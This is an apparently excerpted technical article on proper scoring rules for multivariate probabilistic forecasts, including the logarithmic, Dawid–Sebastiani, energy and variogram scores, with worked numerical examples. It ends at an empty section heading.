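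A more practical difficulty is that the score heavily penalizes outcomes to which the forecast gave a low density. If the density is zero, the score is infinite, and the forecaster's average stays infinite from then on. Bjerregård and Madsen (2021), in *Evaluation of Probabilistic Forecasts*, give an example with a single quantity, the hourly output of a Danish wind farm. They simulated possible outputs from a model and turned the simulations into a density in two ways, by fitting a beta distribution and by smoothing the simulated values. For forecasts one hour ahead, the average logarithmic scores were 3.297 and −1.632, while the CRPS was almost the same, at 0.040 and 0.039. The gap of 4.93 in the logarithmic score means that the smoothed density at the outcome was typically about 140 times as high. Both densities came from the same model, so this gap was mostly due to the choice of curve.

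Whether such severity is a fault depends on how the forecast is used. An insurer who relies on the forecast probability of a rare combination of losses would want to know that it was wrong by a factor of 100. Forecasters can also limit the penalty by mixing 1% of a much broader distribution into the forecast, which raises the score by at most 0.01 whatever the outcome. In the example above, the score falls from 21.33 to 9.08 if the quantities are uncorrelated in the broader distribution and have standard deviations of 3.

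The score can also be misleadingly low when an outcome takes some exact value with positive probability, such as a solar plant's output of zero. A forecaster can place a very narrow spike of density at that value and obtain as low a score as desired whenever it occurs. Gneiting and Raftery report that this problem arose in a 2005 forecasting challenge, where the score encouraged artificially high densities at the discrete target values. Asking forecasters for a probability at such values and a density elsewhere fixes the problem.

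To compute the logarithmic score for an ensemble, the evaluator must first estimate a density, for instance by placing a Gaussian bump around each member. Jordan and colleagues warn that the result is fragile when the outcome falls in the tails, especially with several outcomes. Suppose an observed pair lies two units from the nearest member and far from all the others. Halving the width of the bumps from 0.5 to 0.25 then raises the score by 22.6, although the ensemble has not changed. For statistical models whose parameters are simulated, Jordan and colleagues recommend averaging the forecast density over the simulated parameter values instead, which is possible when the density has a formula once the parameters are known.

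### With a mean and covariance matrix: the Dawid–Sebastiani score

If the forecaster supplies a mean $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the evaluator can use

$$\mathrm{DSS}(\mu,\Sigma;y)=\log\det\Sigma+(y-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(y-\mu).$$

The score goes back to Dawid and Sebastiani's *Coherent dispersion criteria for optimal experimental design* (1999), which studies how to measure the uncertainty that an experiment should reduce. For a Gaussian forecast of $d$ outcomes, the logarithmic score is half the Dawid–Sebastiani score plus the constant $\tfrac d2\log 2\pi$, so both scores rank Gaussian forecasts identically.

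The first term, $\log\det\Sigma$, measures the size of the prediction ellipsoid. The ellipsoid's volume is proportional to $\sqrt{\det\Sigma}$, so this term is twice the logarithm of the volume, up to a constant. The second term, the squared Mahalanobis distance $D^2$, measures how far the outcome fell from the ellipsoid's centre. Shrinking the ellipsoid reduces the first term but increases the second.

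The balance is easy to calculate. If the forecaster multiplies the covariance matrix by $k$, the expected score becomes

$$\log\det\Sigma+d\log k+\frac{\mathbb E[D^2]}{k},$$

which is lowest at $k=\mathbb E[D^2]/d$. When the mean and covariance are right, $\mathbb E[D^2]=d$, so the best choice is $k=1$ and the forecaster has no reason to change anything. With two outcomes, halving the correct covariance matrix costs 0.61 and doubling it costs 0.39, so the score punishes overconfidence more than the equivalent excess of caution.

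In the running example at correlation 0.8, the correct forecast has $\log\det\Sigma=-1.02$ and scores 0.09 at the outcome (1, 1) and 8.98 at (1, −1). A forecast with correlation 0 scores 2 at both points. The correct forecast has the better expected score, 0.98 compared with 2, because outcomes like (1, −1) are rare.

The score is proper for any distribution with finite variances, Gaussian or not, but it is not strictly proper. If the true distribution has mean $\mu_0$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma_0$, the expected score is

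$$\log\det\Sigma+\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^{-1}\Sigma_0)+(\mu_0-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_0-\mu),$$

where $\mathrm{tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Nothing else about either distribution appears in this formula, so every forecast with the right mean and covariance matrix ties for the best score.

In the earlier example with two weather patterns, centred at (−4, 0) and (4, 0), a single Gaussian with the same overall mean and covariance matrix as the correct two-peaked forecast gets the same Dawid–Sebastiani score for every possible outcome, even though it peaks in the gap between the patterns. The logarithmic score distinguishes the two forecasts, with an expected value of 3.53 for the correct forecast and 4.25 for the single Gaussian.

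### When the ensemble is too small

The usual way to compute the Dawid–Sebastiani score for an ensemble is to use the mean and covariance matrix of its members, as the Python library scoringrules does. This fails if there are no more members than quantities being forecast, because the matrix then has no inverse and the logarithm of its determinant is minus infinity. In *Regularized Dawid–Sebastiani score for multivariate ensemble forecasts*, Wilks (2020) says that forecasters have seldom used the score mainly because it requires inverting this matrix.

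When an ensemble has only a few more members than there are outcomes, the score can be computed but is not reliable. *Ensemble size dependence of the logarithmic score* (Leutbecher and Baran, 2024) gives an exact formula for this effect when the forecasts are Gaussian. The formula gives the amount by which the expected logarithmic score is worse for a perfect ensemble, whose members come from the same distribution as the outcome, than for the distribution itself. The table applies this formula. The penalties are twice as large for the Dawid–Sebastiani score.

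| Members | Penalty with 2 outcomes | Penalty with 24 outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.10 | 70 |
| 50 | 0.06 | 9.2 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 2.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.003 | 0.17 |

For large ensembles the penalty is about $d(d+3)/4m$, where $d$ is the number of outcomes and $m$ is the number of members, so it grows roughly with the square of $d$. Suppose the correlation between neighbouring hours is 0.7 and fades geometrically with distance in time. A forecaster who knows each hour's distribution exactly but ignores all correlation then loses 7.7 over 24 hours, so by this score they would beat a perfect 50-member ensemble, which loses 9.2.

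Leutbecher and Baran also derived a correction that removes the penalty on average. Written for the Dawid–Sebastiani score, with $S$ as the covariance matrix of the members and $D^2$ computed from it, the corrected score is

$$\log\det S+\frac{m-d-2}{m-1}\,D^2-c(m,d),$$

where $c$ depends only on the numbers of members and outcomes. The correction requires $m>d+2$. They tested it on 100-member forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts for autumn 2023, using up to 12 outcomes and between 8 and 100 of the members. The uncorrected scores improved considerably as members were added, while the corrected ones stayed very close together, even though weather variables are only roughly Gaussian. The correction removes the average penalty but not the random error in each individual score.

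Wilks instead stabilised the matrix with the graphical lasso, a method that pushes weak entries of the inverse correlation matrix to zero. This reduces the random variation of the score and works even when the ensemble has fewer members than there are outcomes. But the evaluator then scores a smoothed version of the ensemble, so a poor result may partly reflect the smoothing.

### With an ensemble: the energy score

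Gneiting and Raftery introduced the energy score for forecasts of several outcomes. It replaces the absolute differences in the third form of the CRPS with distances in space:

$$\mathrm{ES}(F,y)=\mathbb E\|X-y\|-\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\|X-X'\| .$$

Here $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the forecast, and $\|z\|=\sqrt{z_1^2+\dots+z_d^2}$ is the Euclidean length of $z$. The second term rewards spread. Without that term, a forecaster would do best to put all probability on a single point. When only one quantity is forecast, $\|z\|$ is the absolute value and the energy score is the CRPS. For a point forecast, the score is the distance between forecast and outcome.

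The energy score is strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean. One way to see why is to look at the forecast from all directions. If we project a vector $z$ onto every direction in turn and average the lengths of the projections, the result is proportional to $\|z\|$. The energy score is therefore an average of CRPS values,

$$\mathrm{ES}(F,y)=c_d\times\text{average over directions }u\text{ of }\mathrm{CRPS}(F_u,\;u^\top y),$$

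where $F_u$ is the forecast distribution along direction $u$ and $c_d$ is a constant ($\pi/2$ for two outcomes). The CRPS is strictly proper, so a forecast can match the true distribution's expected score only if it is right along essentially every direction. By Cramér and Wold's theorem, the joint distribution is then right too.

### Two ensembles with the same marginal distributions

The smallest example of this difference uses two ensembles with two members each. Ensemble A consists of (0, 0) and (2, 2), so the two outcomes rise and fall together. Ensemble B consists of (0, 2) and (2, 0), so the outcomes move in opposite directions. In both ensembles, each outcome taken alone is 0 or 2 with equal probability.

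If the outcome is (1, 1), every member of either ensemble is $\sqrt2=1.414$ away. The two members of each ensemble are 2.828 apart. The average distance over all four ordered pairs, two of which pair a member with itself, is 1.414, and half of that is 0.707. Both ensembles therefore score $1.414-0.707=0.707$.

If the outcome is (2, 2), one member of A matches it exactly and the other is 2.828 away, so the average distance is again 1.414 and the score is still 0.707. Both members of B are 2 away, so B scores $2-0.707=1.293$.

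| Outcome | Energy score of A | Energy score of B | Sum of the two CRPS values, A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.707 | 0.707 | 1 |
| (2, 2) | 0.707 | 1.293 | 1 |
| (2, 0) | 1.293 | 0.707 | 1 |

The CRPS values are the same in every row, while the energy score is better for whichever ensemble has the dependence that the outcome suggests. If the two quantities were independent, with all four corners equally likely, A and B would both average 1, while an ensemble with all four corners as members would score 0.854 every time. Neither A nor B has a density or an invertible covariance matrix, so the logarithmic and Dawid–Sebastiani scores cannot be computed for them.

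Pic and colleagues note in their review that, with realistic forecasts, the energy score often changes only slightly when the correlations are wrong. *Probabilistic intraday electricity price forecasting using generative machine learning* (2025) therefore reports it together with the Dawid–Sebastiani score and the variogram score.

### Plain and fair estimates

For an ensemble $x_1,\dots,x_m$, the plain estimate of the energy score averages over all pairs, including each member with itself:

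$$\widehat{\mathrm{ES}}_{\text{plain}}=\frac1m\sum_{i}\|x_i-y\|-\frac1{2m^2}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\|x_i-x_j\| .$$

This is the exact score of the ensemble if we treat its members as the only possible outcomes. The fair estimate leaves out the pairing of members with themselves and so divides by the number of remaining pairs:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{ES}}_{\text{fair}}=\frac1m\sum_{i}\|x_i-y\|-\frac1{2m(m-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}\|x_i-x_j\| .$$

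If the members are independent draws from a distribution, the fair estimate equals that distribution's score on average. *Residual Penalties Versus Algebraic Completion In Conditional Diffusion* (2026) states that the plain estimate is higher by the average distance between different members divided by $2m$. For a perfect ensemble, the expected plain score is therefore too high by a fraction $1/m$, whatever the number of outcomes. This is 10% with 10 members and 2% with 50, so a slightly worse model with 50 members can beat a better one with 10 under the plain estimate.

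The fair estimate is right for comparing the models behind ensembles of different sizes, and *Super-Resolving Coarse-Resolution Weather Forecasts With Flow Matching* (2026) uses it for this reason. If a user will act on only the 10 members supplied, the small ensemble size is a real limitation, and the plain score penalizes it.

Forecasters can also game the fair estimate by choosing members deliberately instead of drawing them at random. With two members and one outcome, the estimate is zero whenever the outcome lies between the members. A forecaster could submit −1,000 and 1,000 every day and get a perfect score as long as the outcomes stayed in that range. The plain estimate for the same ensemble would be 500.

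### Why the distances must not be squared

Gneiting and Raftery define a family of energy scores, with both distances raised to a power $\beta$ between 0 and 2. All are strictly proper for forecasts with a finite average of $\|X\|^\beta$, so a smaller $\beta$ helps when the tails are so heavy that the distribution has no mean. In simulations for a doctoral dissertation, Stock found that a smaller $\beta$ typically also makes it easier to tell forecasts apart by their scores. Most applications use $\beta=1$.

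At $\beta=2$ the score collapses. The average squared distance from the forecast to the outcome is the squared error of the forecast mean plus the total variance, and half the average squared distance between two draws is also the total variance. These cancel:

$$\mathbb E\|X-y\|^2-\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\|X-X'\|^2=\|\mu-y\|^2 .$$

With squared distances, only the error of the mean $\mu$ remains, so ensembles A and B both score 2 at the outcome (2, 2), as does a point forecast of (1, 1). An evaluator who forgets the square root when programming the distance will get plausible numbers that contain no information about uncertainty or dependence.

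### Outcomes in different units

The distance in the energy score adds up squared differences across all outcomes, so an outcome with numerically large errors dominates. Consider two point forecasts of temperature and air pressure. The first is wrong by 1 °C and 400 pascals, the second by 6 °C and 300 pascals. Their scores are 400.0 and 300.1, so the second forecast scores better despite its larger temperature error. In hectopascals, the unit on most weather maps, the pressure errors are 4 and 3, the scores become 4.1 and 6.7, and the first forecast scores better.

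The logarithmic and Dawid–Sebastiani scores don't have this problem, because a change of units shifts all forecasters' scores by the same amount. The energy score keeps its ranking of forecasters only if all outcomes are rescaled by the same factor. *Residual Penalties Versus Algebraic Completion In Conditional Diffusion* contains a less obvious case of mixed units, with five magnetic quantities forecast at twelve points in time. Errors in the field's components are in nanotesla, but errors in the variance of its strength are in nanotesla squared. Switching to microtesla would divide the component errors by a thousand and the variance errors by a million.

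The usual solution is to standardise. The evaluator chooses a scale $s_i$ for each outcome, divides both the members and the observation by it, and computes the energy score from the results:

$$\|x-y\|_s=\sqrt{\sum_i\Big(\frac{x_i-y_i}{s_i}\Big)^2}.$$

The score remains strictly proper, since Pic and colleagues show that any invertible transformation preserves strict propriety. But the evaluator must use the same scales for all forecasters and fix them before seeing the forecasts and outcomes.

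Dividing by each forecast's own standard deviation makes the score improper. If a single outcome is standard normal, the correct forecast has an expected CRPS of 0.56, and dividing by its standard deviation of 1 changes nothing. A normal forecast with an enormous standard deviation has an enormous expected CRPS, but dividing by that standard deviation gives only 0.23, so the useless forecast appears more than twice as good as the correct one.

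The standard deviation of past observations is a common choice for $s_i$, but it can give too little weight to quantities that vary strongly with the seasons. Over a year, temperature may have a standard deviation of 8 °C, mostly because of the seasons, while the typical forecast error is 2 °C. If wind speed has a standard deviation of 3 metres per second and a typical error of 2, the standardised errors are 0.25 for temperature and 0.67 for wind, so wind dominates the score. Dividing instead by the typical error of a simple reference forecast, estimated on earlier data, avoids this.

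Standardising is not always desirable. If all outcomes are costs in euros, a large error in one matters more than a small error in another, and keeping the original units preserves this difference. Even with a single unit, though, places or hours with larger errors will influence the score more, which for 24 hourly prices usually means the evening peak.

Another option is to score each variable separately. *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models* (2026) computes the energy score across the grid points of a map for one weather variable at a time. This avoids mixing units but cannot test whether variables such as temperature and humidity vary together correctly. Landry, Gouttevin and colleagues (2026), in *STIPP*, combine the two approaches. They train a machine-learning model to forecast temperature, humidity, wind and precipitation at weather stations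 in the French Alps by minimizing the fair energy score. They compute the score on normalised values over the time steps of one variable at one station, and average the results so that no variable dominates. They doubt that a single energy score could pick up all the relevant structure of a full global forecast, which has vastly more dimensions than the ensemble has members.

### Reporting the result

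An energy score of 3.4 is hard to interpret by itself, because even the perfect forecast's expected score depends on the number of outcomes and the dependence between them. If the outcomes are independent and standard normal, that expected score is 0.56 for one outcome, 0.89 for two and 3.43 for 24. For two standard normal outcomes with correlation 0.8, it is 0.84. An evaluator therefore can't compare average scores for different sets of outcomes, or for different periods if one was harder to predict.

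A skill score makes the result easier to interpret by comparing it with a reference forecast for the same cases:

$$\text{skill}=1-\frac{\text{average energy score of the forecast}}{\text{average energy score of the reference}} .$$

The skill score is 1 for a perfect point forecast, 0 for a forecast no better than the reference, and negative for a worse one. The reference is often the long-run distribution or an established model. Pohle, Zahn and Lerch (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons*, report skill for joint forecasts of economic growth, inflation and the US federal funds rate. A model whose parameters change over time improved on one with constant parameters by 15% at the shortest horizon, and the advantage gradually declined at longer horizons.

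When the long-run distribution is the reference forecast for several outcomes, it should consist of complete past observations, such as whole days of hourly prices. If the evaluator draws each hour from a different day, the reference loses all dependence between hours and becomes easier to beat.

Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. The outcome also affects the reference's score in the denominator, so the same improvement counts for more on outcomes for which the reference does well. A forecaster judged on the skill of a single forecast would therefore gain by shading it towards those outcomes. For probabilities of yes-or-no events, this incentive disappears as the number of independent forecasts grows, and Gneiting and Raftery think the same may hold for other scores. Skill scores are less suitable as a basis for rewards,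 but they are safe for reporting because, once the forecasts are in, ranking them by skill against the same reference gives the same order as ranking them by average score.

The logarithmic and Dawid–Sebastiani scores can be negative and have no natural zero, so percentages make no sense for them. The evaluator should instead report the difference from the reference's score. A difference of 0.7 in the average logarithmic score means that the better forecast typically assigned the outcome about twice the density.

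### Computing cost

If the density has a formula, the logarithmic score requires evaluating it once per forecast. The Dawid–Sebastiani score requires about $md^2$ operations to estimate the covariance matrix and $d^3$ to factorise it, which is fast for 24 outcomes but slow for thousands.

The slow part of computing the energy score is finding the distance between every pair of members, which takes about $m^2d$ operations. Jordan and colleagues explain that with one outcome, sorting the members reduces the computation for the CRPS from order $m^2$ to order $m\log m$. Points in several dimensions have no such order to sort by. Each forecast has only 1,225 pairs with 50 members, but about 50 million with 10,000 simulated draws. If the draws are independent, the evaluator can average only the distances between consecutive draws, $\|x_1-x_2\|, \|x_2-x_3\|, \ldots$. This takes about 10,000 distances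 and still estimates the spread term without bias, though with somewhat more random error.

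## Scoring the dependence between outcomes: the variogram score and its alternatives

The energy score often changes little when a forecast gets the correlations wrong, so forecasters often add a score that focuses on dependence. The most common is the variogram score, which Scheuerer and Hamill (2015) proposed for weather forecasts in *Variogram-Based Proper Scoring Rules for Probabilistic Forecasts of Multivariate Quantities*.

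### How the variogram score works

The score looks at differences between outcomes. If the wind at two neighbouring sites moves together, the difference between them is usually small, and a forecast with the right dependence should say so. For a forecast $F$ of $d$ outcomes, with $X$ drawn from $F$, the score is

$$\mathrm{VS}_p(F,y)=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}w_{ij}\Big(\mathbb E|X_i-X_j|^p-|y_i-y_j|^p\Big)^2 .$$

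For each pair of outcomes, the evaluator takes the absolute difference between the two in every ensemble member, raises it to the power $p$ and averages over the members. The evaluator then subtracts the observed absolute difference, raised to the same power, and squares the result. The weights $w_{ij}$ determine how much each pair counts. The score is named after the variogram, a tool in spatial statistics that describes how differences between places grow with distance.

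Ensemble A has members (0, 0) and (2, 2), and ensemble B has members (0, 2) and (2, 0). The outcome is (1, 1), and $p=0.5$. The observed difference is 0. Both members of A also have a difference of 0, so A scores 0. Both members of B have a difference of 2, whose square root is 1.414, so B scores $1.414^2=2$. The energy score was 0.707 for both ensembles at this outcome.

The formula counts each pair twice, once as $(i,j)$ and once as $(j,i)$, which would give B a score of 4. Some programs count each pair once, so published values may differ by a factor of two. The examples below count each pair once and use $p=0.5$ unless otherwise stated.

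For each pair, the score is just the squared error of a forecast mean. If the true distribution is $G$, the expected score of one pair with weight 1 is

$$\mathrm{Var}_G\big(|Y_i-Y_j|^p\big)+\Big(\mathbb E_F|X_i-X_j|^p-\mathbb E_G|Y_i-Y_j|^p\Big)^2 .$$

The first term doesn't depend on the forecast, and the second is zero for the true distribution, so the score is proper. In the running example, where the true correlation is 0.8, the expected score is 0.08 for the correct forecast, 0.18 for a forecast with correlation 0, and 0.31 for one with correlation −0.8.

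Small ensembles raise the variogram score too. The average of $|X_i-X_j|^p$ over $m$ independent members has random error, which raises a perfect ensemble's expected score by a fraction $1/m$, as with the plain energy score. Subtracting the sample variance of $|X_i-X_j|^p$, divided by $m$, from each pair's squared gap removes this penalty on average.

### What the score misses

The score is not strictly proper, because any forecast with the right average of $|X_i-X_j|^p$ for every pair gets the same expected score as the true distribution. For example, adding 10 to every outcome in every member leaves all differences unchanged. So does adding a different random amount to each member, as long as every outcome in that member gets the same amount. A forecast can therefore be very uncertain about the overall level of wind or prices without getting a worse score.

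The variogram score can also fail to detect wrong correlations. In the running example, the difference $Y_1-Y_2$ has variance $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$ if both outcomes have standard deviation $\sigma$ and correlation $\rho$. With $\sigma=1$ and $\rho=0.8$, this variance is 0.4. A forecast with no correlation and $\sigma=0.447$ also gives 0.4, so it gets the same variogram score as the correct forecast for every outcome.

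Two forecasts can also get the same score when their differences are distributed differently. At $p=0.5$, a forecast in which two outcomes always differ by 1 ties with one in which they differ by 0 or 4 with equal probability, because the average square root of the difference is 1 in both cases. And since the score only uses pairs, it can't detect dependence that appears only among three or more outcomes. Suppose two outcomes are independent fair coin flips, coded 0 and 1, and the third is 1 exactly when the first two differ. Any two of the three are independent, so this forecast gets the same score as one of three independent flips.

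### Errors in the marginal distributions

A poor variogram score doesn't always mean that the dependence is wrong. If we add 2 to the second outcome of ensemble A, its members become (0, 2) and (2, 4). The two outcomes now differ by 2 in each member, so the ensemble gets the same variogram score as B, although its outcomes still rise and fall together. Errors in spread can also worsen the score. If a forecast in the running example has the right correlation of 0.8 but standard deviations of 2 instead of 1, its expected score rises from 0.08 to 0.15.

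The comparison is cleaner when the forecasts have identical marginal distributions. Hirsch and Ziel (2026), in *Probabilistic Forecasting for Day-ahead Electricity Prices, Battery Trading Strategies*, arranged this for German electricity prices from the end of 2018 to 2023. They simulated prices for each hour of the day and reordered them so that each version of the forecast contained the same values for each hour but combined them differently. The CRPS was 10.77 whether the hours were independent or had correlations estimated from past data. Adding the correlations reduced the variogram score from 3.27 to 2.60, or 21%, and the energy score from 65.0 to 62.7, or 3.5%. (The larger percentage doesn't by itself make the variogram score better at telling forecasts apart, because that also depends on how much each score varies from day to day.)

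### Choosing the power, the weights and the scale

Scheuerer and Hamill recommend $p=0.5$, and $p=1$ is also common. A higher power gives large differences more influence. If the forecast expects no difference between two sites, an observed difference of 16 adds 16 times as much to the score as a difference of 1 when $p=0.5$, 256 times as much when $p=1$, and 65,536 times as much when $p=2$. With $p=2$, a single storm can therefore determine which forecast scores better. A higher power also requires lighter tails, since the score needs finite means at $p=0.5$, finite variances at $p=1$ and finite fourth moments at $p=2$.

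The choice of $p$ can change how models rank. Roordink and Hess (2024), in *Scoring rule nets*, tested eight versions of forecasting models on simulated data. In an experiment with two outcomes, the model with the best variogram score at $p=0.5$ and $p=1$ was not the best at $p=2$. An evaluator should choose $p$ before seeing the results or report scores for several values of $p$.

With equal weights, pairs that are far apart and barely related can outweigh the informative ones. For example, 24 hourly prices form 276 pairs, of which only 23 are neighbouring hours. Weights inversely proportional to the distance in time raise the neighbours' share of the total weight from 8% to 35% and reduce the share of pairs more than 12 hours apart from 24% to 6%. Pic and colleagues note that such weights can make it easier to distinguish forecasts if dependence fades with distance. An evaluator who cares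 about one distance can give weight only to pairs that far apart. The weights must not depend on the forecast or the outcome, or the score may no longer be proper.

Outcomes in different units need standardising first. One of Roordink and Hess's datasets records pregnancy length in weeks and birth weight in grams. For a baby born after 40 weeks weighing 3,500 grams, the raw difference is 3,460. A birth four weeks earlier at the same weight would give 3,464, so the score would depend almost entirely on weight. Roordink and Hess subtract each outcome's mean in the training data and divide by its standard deviation. A difference of zero then means that both outcomes are the same number of standard deviations above, or below, their means.

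Subtracting the mean can matter a lot for the variogram score, even when the units agree. It makes no difference to the energy score, which compares each outcome only with itself. Suppose evening prices are on average 60 euros above night prices, and both have a standard deviation of 10. If the true correlation is 0.8, a forecaster who reports −0.8 raises the expected variogram score by only 0.01. If the two means were equal, the same mistake would raise it by 2.3. The square root is almost a straight line around 60, so its average hardly responds to the spread of the differences. Subtracting each hour's long-run mean from both forecasts and observations solves this.

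### A general recipe: transform, score, add up

The variogram score turns a pair of outcomes into a single number, $|x_i-x_j|^p$, and then applies the squared error. In Pic and colleagues' generalisation, the evaluator picks a quantity that matters to the user, computes it for every ensemble member and for the observation, and applies a proper score to the results. The evaluator can also add up the scores for several quantities, using non-negative weights.

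The result is always proper. It is strictly proper if at least one part with positive weight uses a strictly proper score and a transformation that can be reversed to recover the original outcomes. A total or a maximum loses information, so scores based on these alone are proper but not strictly proper.

The total is the natural choice for the power station that serves two cities. In the running example, the sum of the two demand deviations has a standard deviation of 1.90 at correlation 0.8 and 0.63 at correlation −0.8. If the true correlation is 0.8, the correct forecast has an expected CRPS of 1.07 for the sum. Assuming independence raises this to 1.09, and assuming a correlation of −0.8 raises it to 1.24. Each city's own CRPS would be the same under all three forecasts.

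Which forecast scores better can depend on the quantity being scored. The table compares ensembles A and B by the variogram score, the CRPS of the total and the CRPS of the peak, which is the larger of the two outcomes. Each cell gives A's score first.

| Outcome | Variogram score (A, B) | Total (A, B) | Peak (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0, 2 | 1, 0 | 0.5, 1 |
| (2, 2) | 0, 2 | 1, 2 | 0.5, 0 |
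| (2, 0) | 2, 0 | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0 |

When the outcomes are (2, 2), B gets a perfect score for the peak because both its members have a peak of 2, even though it forecasts that the outcomes will move in opposite directions. So a good score for one quantity is evidence only about the forecast of that quantity.

The evaluator has to transform each member before averaging. Both members of B have a peak of 2, but their average, (1, 1), has a peak of only 1. The same thing happens with hourly prices if the members peak at different hours.

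For forecasts on a map, Pic and colleagues suggest scoring the mean over a region, because a storm forecast slightly in the wrong place otherwise counts as two errors, one where it was forecast and one where it occurred. Another option is to score the share of places or days above a threshold, which suits warnings. Suppose a heat warning depends on three consecutive hot days. If the ensemble members predict an average of two days above the threshold and all three turn out hot, the squared error of the share is $(2/3-1)^2=0.11$.

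One can also compute the energy score on small patches of a map and add up the results, which falls between scoring single outcomes and scoring the full joint distribution. This tests dependence within each patch but not between patches that don't overlap. As with the energy score itself, the parts of the map with the largest typical errors dominate the total.

### Copula scores

A more direct way to isolate dependence is to remove the marginal distributions. By Sklar's theorem, any joint distribution consists of its marginals and a copula, which is a joint distribution whose marginals are all uniform between 0 and 1. The copula contains all the dependence and is unique if the marginals are continuous. Replacing each value in an outcome with its marginal cumulative probability converts the outcome to the copula scale. In the running example, (2, −2) becomes (0.977, 0.023).

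Ziel and Berk (2019), in *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation*, apply the energy, variogram and Dawid–Sebastiani scores to the copula. Of the three, only the energy score is strictly proper for the copula. The outcomes' units don't affect these scores, because the copula stays the same under any increasing transformation of the individual outcomes.

A copula score does not evaluate the marginals, so Ziel and Berk multiply it by a weighted sum of the CRPS values. They prefer multiplying to adding because the CRPS depends on the units and the copula score does not. Changing the currency, for example, would change their relative weight in a sum. They state that the product is strictly proper if both parts are strictly proper and the marginals are continuous. This result applies to the product of the two expected scores, so the evaluator should average each score over all cases before multiplying.

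Multiplying the CRPS by the copula energy score case by case is not proper in general, because the weight on each day's CRPS then depends on that day's outcome. For two independent outcomes, the copula energy score is about four times as high at a corner of the unit square as at its centre. Extreme days would therefore count for more, and forecasters would gain by reporting marginals that are too wide.

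Converting the observation also requires the true marginals, which nobody knows. Using the forecaster's own marginals instead can let a bad forecast beat the true one. If these marginals are too wide, the converted observations cluster around 0.5, where the copula energy score tends to be low. Ziel and Berk instead rank the converted values of each outcome over the whole test period and use the ranks, which are uniform by construction. The score for one day then depends on all the other days, so this method needs a long test period and can't score a single forecast. It also can't correct marginal errors that change from day to day.

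### Conditional CRPS

Roordink and Hess keep the CRPS but apply it to one outcome after another. For two outcomes, one version of their conditional CRPS is

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F_1,\,y_1)+\mathrm{CRPS}(F_{2\mid Y_1=y_1},\,y_2),$$

where the second term uses the forecast for $Y_2$ given the observed value of $Y_1$. At the outcome (2, −2) in the running example, the first term is 1.45 whatever the correlation. With correlation 0.8, the observed −2 is very surprising given the first value and adds 3.26, for a total of 4.71. With correlation −0.8 it adds only 0.24, for a total of 1.70. The logarithmic score, which uses the same chain, penalizes the surprise much more heavily.

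With more outcomes, the chain continues by conditioning each outcome on all earlier ones. This full chain is strictly proper for forecasts that have a joint density and for forecasts of discrete outcomes, but not for every mixture of the two. The score depends on the order of the outcomes, which is natural for hours but arbitrary for sites on a map.

The main requirement is that the forecast supply its conditional distributions. Formulas exist for Gaussian distributions, their mixtures and a few other families. An ensemble of 50 members usually has no member in which the first outcome exactly equals the observed value, so the evaluator would first have to fit a distribution. Conditioning on many outcomes also means inverting large matrices, so Roordink and Hess condition on at most one other outcome when they train their models. With three or more outcomes, this version is proper but not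 strictly proper. For example, it would miss the dependence among the three coin flips.

### The order of the outcomes: a score based on Kendall's tau

An operator who uses a battery to trade electricity wants to know which hours will be cheap and which expensive. For this purpose, Hirsch and Ziel propose a score based on Kendall's tau, a measure of how well two rankings agree. For two sequences of prices, $\tau$ is the share of pairs of hours whose prices are in the same order in both sequences, minus the share whose prices are in opposite orders. It is 1 if the rankings agree completely and −1 if one reverses the other. With three hours, a forecast that swaps two neighbours in the ranking gets two of the three pairs right, so $\tau$ is 1/3.

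If no prices are tied, the score is

$$\mathrm{KS}(F,y)=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\,\tau(X,X')-\mathbb E\,\tau(X,y),$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the forecast. This is the general form for scores of this type. The formula printed in Hirsch and Ziel's paper has different coefficients and would not be proper. The score can be computed directly from an ensemble. A forecast whose members all rank the hours correctly scores 0, however wrong the prices are, so the score is proper but not strictly proper.

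It is also a less general test of dependence than its name suggests, because it compares the order of the outcomes within a single day. With two outcomes, the score depends only on which is larger. In the running example, each is larger half the time whatever the correlation, so forecasts with correlations 0.8 and −0.8 both score 0.5 at every outcome. The score detects wrong dependence only if the error changes the forecast ranking of the hours. It also requires outcomes that can be meaningfully ranked against each other, so it can't be used for temperature and air pressure together.

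### Emphasising extreme events

Some users care mostly about rare combinations, such as heavy rain on two consecutive days. Scoring only the days on which such an event occurred would favour forecasters who always predict one. Allen, Ginsbourger and Ziegel (2022), in *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores*, take three methods that avoid this problem and extend them to the energy and variogram scores.

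Threshold weighting moves all uninteresting points to one place before scoring. Suppose a flood requires more than 20 millimetres of rain on each of two days. The evaluator keeps points that meet this condition and moves all others to (20, 20), in both the forecast and the observation. If a forecast has two members, (30, 30) and (5, 40), the second becomes (20, 20), and the energy score is 3.5 whether the outcome is (30, 30) or a day without a flood. A forecast that exaggerates the risk by putting both members at (30, 30) scores 0 if that flood happens and 14.1 if no flood does. If the two outcomes are equally likely, the exaggerated forecast averages 7.1, twice the score of the first forecast, which gives the flood its correct probability.

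This score is not strictly proper for the whole distribution, since it treats all outcomes without a flood alike. But only forecasts with the right probabilities throughout the flood region get the best expected score. The variogram version doesn't guarantee this. Here it would give both the flood (30, 30) and the dry point (20, 20) a difference of zero.

Outcome weighting scores only the days on which the event occurred, but compares the outcome with the forecast's conditional distribution given the event. It therefore tests the forecast severity of the event but not its forecast probability, which needs a separate score. It also cannot be computed if no ensemble member falls in the region that defines the event, as often happens with rare events.

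The third method, vertical re-scaling, multiplies the distances in the score by weights for the points involved and adds a correction that keeps the score proper. If every weight is 0 or 1, it is equivalent to threshold weighting that moves the points with weight 0 to a suitably chosen place. *Weighted verification tools to evaluate univariate and multivariate forecasts* (Allen, Bhend and colleagues, 2022) generally recommends vertical re-scaling for several outcomes because it also works with weights that rise gradually. Threshold weighting needs a transformation, and there is no standard way to construct one for such weights.

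### Pairing a dependence score with a strictly proper one

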